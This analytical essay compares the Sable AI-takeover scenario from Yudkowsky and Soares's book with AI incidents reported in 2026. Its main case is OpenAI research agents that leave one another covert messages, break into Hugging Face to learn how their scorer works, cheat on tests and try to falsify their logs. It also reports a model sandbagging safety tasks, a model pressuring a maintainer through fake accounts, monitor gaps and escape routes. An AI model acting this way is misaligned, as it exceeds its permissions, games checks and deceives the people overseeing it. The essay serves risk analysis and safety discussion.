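Kaveh is writing about *AI 2027*, and only part of the argument applies to Sable. Sable doesn't have to duplicate the world's supply chains, because people keep running them until robots take over. It doesn't need a synchronised attack either, because a single laboratory leak starts the pandemic. Kaveh's doubts about undetected preparation do apply in full, since Sable commits fraud, theft and sabotage for months before the outbreak. The point about chess also applies, because Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the chess engine Stockfish.

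Kraus doubts the scenario's laboratory work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would run simulations, get everything it could out of existing data, design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster tools. Kraus grants that this could greatly speed up research, but not that it would make microscopic self-copying factories easy to build, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. His objection affects how the scenario unfolds but not whether humanity loses, since the factories appear after humanity has lost.

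The virus is a greater weakness, because Sable designs it before becoming superintelligent and much of the plot depends on its working as planned. A reader who finds that implausible has good reason to reject this route, but to reject the ending too, they would have to believe that no other weapon could do the job. Kraus treats the obstacles Sable faces as places to build defences. If companies guarded their model weights better and laboratories tightened security, a real Sable would have a harder time.

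### A retelling with a more familiar AI

The AI in Context video shows that much of the story works without Sable's unusual design. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and trains its own weights directly. The makers also changed the episode of the withheld Riemann proof.

These changes resolve Greenblatt's complaint that parallel scaling would first appear in a weak form, and much of the worry about one new technique producing a sudden jump. Viewers can picture this Sable as a later version of the models they already use.

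Other difficulties get worse. Monitors can read reasoning written in words, so Sable has to keep its plans out of that reasoning or keep the monitors from noticing them. Its copies are separate minds that must stay loyal to a common plan, and Mowshowitz already counted cooperation among the copies as a hard step. The video's Sable also risks changing its goals by training itself, a risk the book's Sable takes care to avoid.

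The new design also doesn't provide the evidence that Barnett and colleagues ask for, or add the years of weaker AI that Shlegeris says are missing. It may even strengthen Shlegeris's case, because if Sable is only a more capable version of existing models, what people learned from those models is more likely to apply to it.

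## How the story compares with events up to December 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the details of the Sable story as predictions, so a detail that hasn't happened doesn't refute the book. The details are still worth checking because some readers dismissed the story on the grounds that nothing like it would ever happen. The plot implies at least eight testable forecasts. The story gives no date, so "differs" means only that a forecast had not come true by December 2026.

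| Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A leading model remembers what it has learned from one job to the next | Matches in part: agents kept notes outside the model |
| A leading model does most of its thinking in a form that people cannot read | Differs |
| A model works as one mind across many thousands of machines | Differs: many separate agents cooperated |
| A model hides an important ability from its developer | Cannot yet be judged |
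| A model reasons about how its own training will shape later models | Matches |
| A model gets out of its developer's systems and runs where the developer cannot stop it | Matches in part: agents got out, but the developer could still stop them |
| One AI is far ahead of all its rivals | Differs |
| People see warnings and make no effective response | Cannot yet be judged |

Much of the evidence comes from a single incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

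### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, separate copies that each worked on a task, and meant to keep many of these agents offline and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. The first message dates from 12 May. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage caused by the agents in early July did not realize that agents had been communicating. They treated the outage as a security problem. The repairs happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed.

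The tests measured how well models could find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI ran them without all the safeguards on its public products. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board and asked for help.

Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised the opening of the Sable story, is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined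 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to detect this and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information on how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

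Some agents assigned work and others recruited helpers. Some agreed to ruin their own chances of completing a task so that the rest could learn from the failure. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognised that doing so was unethical and outside their assignment. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded in small trials. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

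Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in "a significant security incident", the German broadcaster DW reported. Fuller accounts appeared on 26 August. The outside researchers' agreement with OpenAI let the company remove non-public information from their report and barred them from assessing the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

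Forlini (2026) noted that day, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI still had not disclosed the whole story. In early September, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Sydney Von Arx had discovered OpenAI's agents using public wikis as another message board. A week later, Linford (2026) reported, in *Independent Researchers Trace OpenAI's Agents to a May Attack*, that outsiders had traced hundreds of malicious software packages to the company's agents. The agents had uploaded the packages to a public registry two months before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had not disclosed the uploads.

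### How far the models resemble Sable

Sable stores what it learns within itself. OpenAI's agents wrote notes outside the model, often at first just as reminders to themselves, and other agents found and used them. For a few days, the notes worked much like Sable's memory. One agent passed its research to another with a larger budget, which continued it. But anyone who deleted the files also deleted what the group had learned, as OpenAI did by accident in July.

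The agents also reasoned in words. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by August, which reads a model's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but nobody had switched on such monitoring for these tests. In the story, Galvanic's monitors are running but can't follow Sable's thoughts. OpenAI's problem is much easier to fix, because its monitors could follow the agents' thoughts if they were running. That fix works only while models keep reasoning in words. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives keeping that reasoning readable as an example of the safety measures AI companies should be more willing to pay for.

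In the book, Sable is one mind thinking across 200,000 chips. The agents in the incident were separate, and they duplicated work, got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. On this point, the AI in Context video, whose Sable runs as many separate copies, was closer to what happened than the book. Mowshowitz had counted cooperation among all the copies as one of the story's hard steps. That step now looks less hard, though these agents had an unusually good reason to cooperate, since they all expected to face the same scorer.

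In the book, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis but hides this ability. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge did prove it in November 2026, but the result was public at once. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. The proof was one of many mathematical results that AI produced in quick succession, which supports Greenblatt's complaint that a model this capable would not arrive in a world that earlier models had barely changed.

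Even when a model announces a proof, it or another model could still be holding something back, and nobody could report concealment that succeeded. The closest reported parallel is a finding, which Mowshowitz (2026) linked to in *AI #194*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. Because this was discovered, it is not a secret on the scale of Sable's, but it suggests that developers can't take a model's test results as the limit of what it can do.

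The forecast about training has the clearest match. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this Chinese model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. The match is less impressive as a forecast because the book, in a passage that AI in Context quotes, compares what Sable does here to something Claude had tried in 2024.

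OpenAI's incident suggests a more mundane way for training to go wrong, one that requires no agent to plan it. Probing of forbidden systems and unauthorised communication both became more common over a training run that helped to produce the model, and training rewarded some of the cheating. If this is typical, a developer should worry at least as much about what it rewards by mistake as about a model that schemes to shape its successors.

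### Escape and rivals

The agents got onto the internet and into another company's servers, which many readers of the book had thought implausible for a model under test, but they did not set themselves up elsewhere. OpenAI's account mentions no theft of the model's weights, and activity on the message board fell sharply as the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators. OpenAI (2026) announced in an update on 28 July that it had since deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Galvanic could not have done any of this to the copy of Sable on 2,000 stolen GPUs, so an AI in that position would be far harder to deal with than anything OpenAI faced in July.

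Another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, also misbehaved that month in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The model resembled Sable in trying to manipulate a stranger, but it didn't have to escape from anything because the testers had given it internet access.

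No single AI was far ahead. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index of ability and trailed it by three points on another. Sable is well ahead of its competitors when it sabotages them, and no model had such a lead in 2026. The incident is weak evidence about whether rival AIs would inform on each other, as Kraus hopes, because most of the agents were built from one model.

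### Whether people responded to the warnings

People in the story never learn that an AI is behind their troubles, and each sign looks to them like the work of a human hacker or a reckless scientist. In 2026, people learned within weeks that an AI was responsible, and the developer itself described the incident as a "warning shot". The six weeks before that discovery look more like the story. A team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and going online in late May, and the company repaired the damage and restarted the tests without understanding what it had seen.

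OpenAI then delayed its most advanced training runs. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning when they use tools in training and tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

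Even so, a research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains them with no live internet connection and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The incident seems to be partly a safeguard failing two months after the company promised to strengthen it, and partly the company catching a smaller problem sooner and stopping work.

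On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Members of Congress also demanded urgent action. But in August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had chosen not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced models.

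The states had moved further. Since January 2026, well before the attack, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The story has less regulation than this. The state laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. That would help with the sort of incident that OpenAI left outsiders to discover, but would not by itself stop a dangerous training run.

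Whether the response in 2026 is enough depends on how much time is left. Jurkovic's median estimate for superintelligence, if nobody slows development, is early 2028, the same year as the first Illinois audits. Jurkovic thinks that in a substantial share of cases, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months. The essay recommends lobbying Washington for such a measure only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which implies that this attack was too small to move the federal government. The response looks like a reasonable start if superintelligence is decades away, but if Jurkovic is right about the date, it looks more like the aside in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company that catches its AI in time and a government that argues about what to do next.

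There may not be a better warning than this one, because these agents reasoned in plain words and left tens of thousands of messages behind, and a more capable model with something to hide might do neither. Patel (2026) gave *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with the METR researcher, the heading "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

### The authors' assessment, and some changes of mind

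Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026, with an essay written with Duncan Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They recall how AI agents learned to automate hours of programming work, and how Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state in its Mythos model by March. The phrase suggests that the model surprised its developer, which is also how the Sable story starts. They then follow OpenAI's agents from their first excursions in May to the attack in July, and complain that the company admitted only part of what had happened at the end of that month, with the worst emerging in August.

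The essay also borrows the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a series of secret AI "civilizations" that chose leaders, argued and sacrificed themselves. Wijk and colleagues document coordinators, disputes and agents that gave up their own tasks for the group, which supports the description even though it sounds exaggerated. But the word "civilization" doesn't convey that the agents were only trying to get a passing mark.

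The incident changed some minds. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, somebody who had helped to make a video about the book describes having found it increasingly silly, especially the idea that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. The writer used to put the risk of doom at 5 to 15%, and now considers a serious loss of control the default unless society responds, but still thinks it more likely than not that society will change course. The writer says both opinions rest largely on gut feeling. The writer had felt that such things don't happen, and one counterexample is enough to correct that, but it doesn't establish how often they will happen or how badly they will end.

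A critical reviewer shifted position for a different reason. In the *Book Review* published by the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, the reviewer had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The republished version added a result from Anthropic, which had models grade transcripts. About 74% of their judgments were favourable when they believed that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, compared with 3% for the same transcripts when they believed that a good grade would lead to punishment. The reviewer concluded that these models were steering by expected consequences, which was a step towards having a goal but not yet a goal. A commenter thought the Hugging Face attack was a much clearer case of AIs wanting something.

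Some forecasters also moved their dates, mostly because AI was quickly speeding up AI research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AIs might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this and similar updates from others in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and notes that there are still many sceptics.

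### Why a match in the details says little about the ending

The incident is strong evidence against the view that AI agents would never break into a company, but it hardly favors Yudkowsky and Soares over their better-informed critics. An event supports one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first, and Barnett and colleagues would also expect an AI to break into a company, get caught and prompt new safeguards during the long middle period they predict.

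The story was also likely to match some real events. Yudkowsky and Soares took several of its features from research already under way when they wrote it, including reasoning in vectors, which had shown promise in late 2024. Sable also has several possible plans at many obstacles in the plot, so a real incident has several chances to resemble the story, and each resemblance is less remarkable.

The *Changing Lanes* review breaks the argument into five claims, all of which must hold. The first is that AI will develop preferences, and the later ones include that it will try to eliminate people and that it will succeed. Suppose a reader gives the first claim a 60% chance and each later claim a 70% chance if the ones before it are true. With these invented numbers, the chance that all five hold is about 14%. If the events of 2026 persuade that reader to raise the first claim to 90%, the total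 rises only to about 22%. Yudkowsky and Soares would give every claim a much higher probability, as their conclusion requires, but their reasons were already in the book before the events of 2026.

Nothing in 2026 tested the later steps of the story. We can learn very little about pandemics or robot factories from an intrusion into some servers. Kaveh, writing four months after the attack, had always assumed that machines could surpass people, and disputes only that they could or would then kill everyone.

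The mismatches are also weak evidence, for similar reasons. Readable reasoning and close rivals make the real world of 2026 safer than Galvanic's world, but either could change with the next generation of models.

A better test would be whether the lessons from weaker models still work on stronger ones, because the two sides make different predictions about that. OpenAI found that its research model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when it ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues could cite this as evidence that safeguards work. The Effective Altruism Forum essay draws the opposite lesson, that the models only look aligned while such safeguards are in place. Repeating the measurement on much more capable models, with and without the safeguards, would show whether any narrowing of the gap came from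 the models behaving better or from the safeguards failing.
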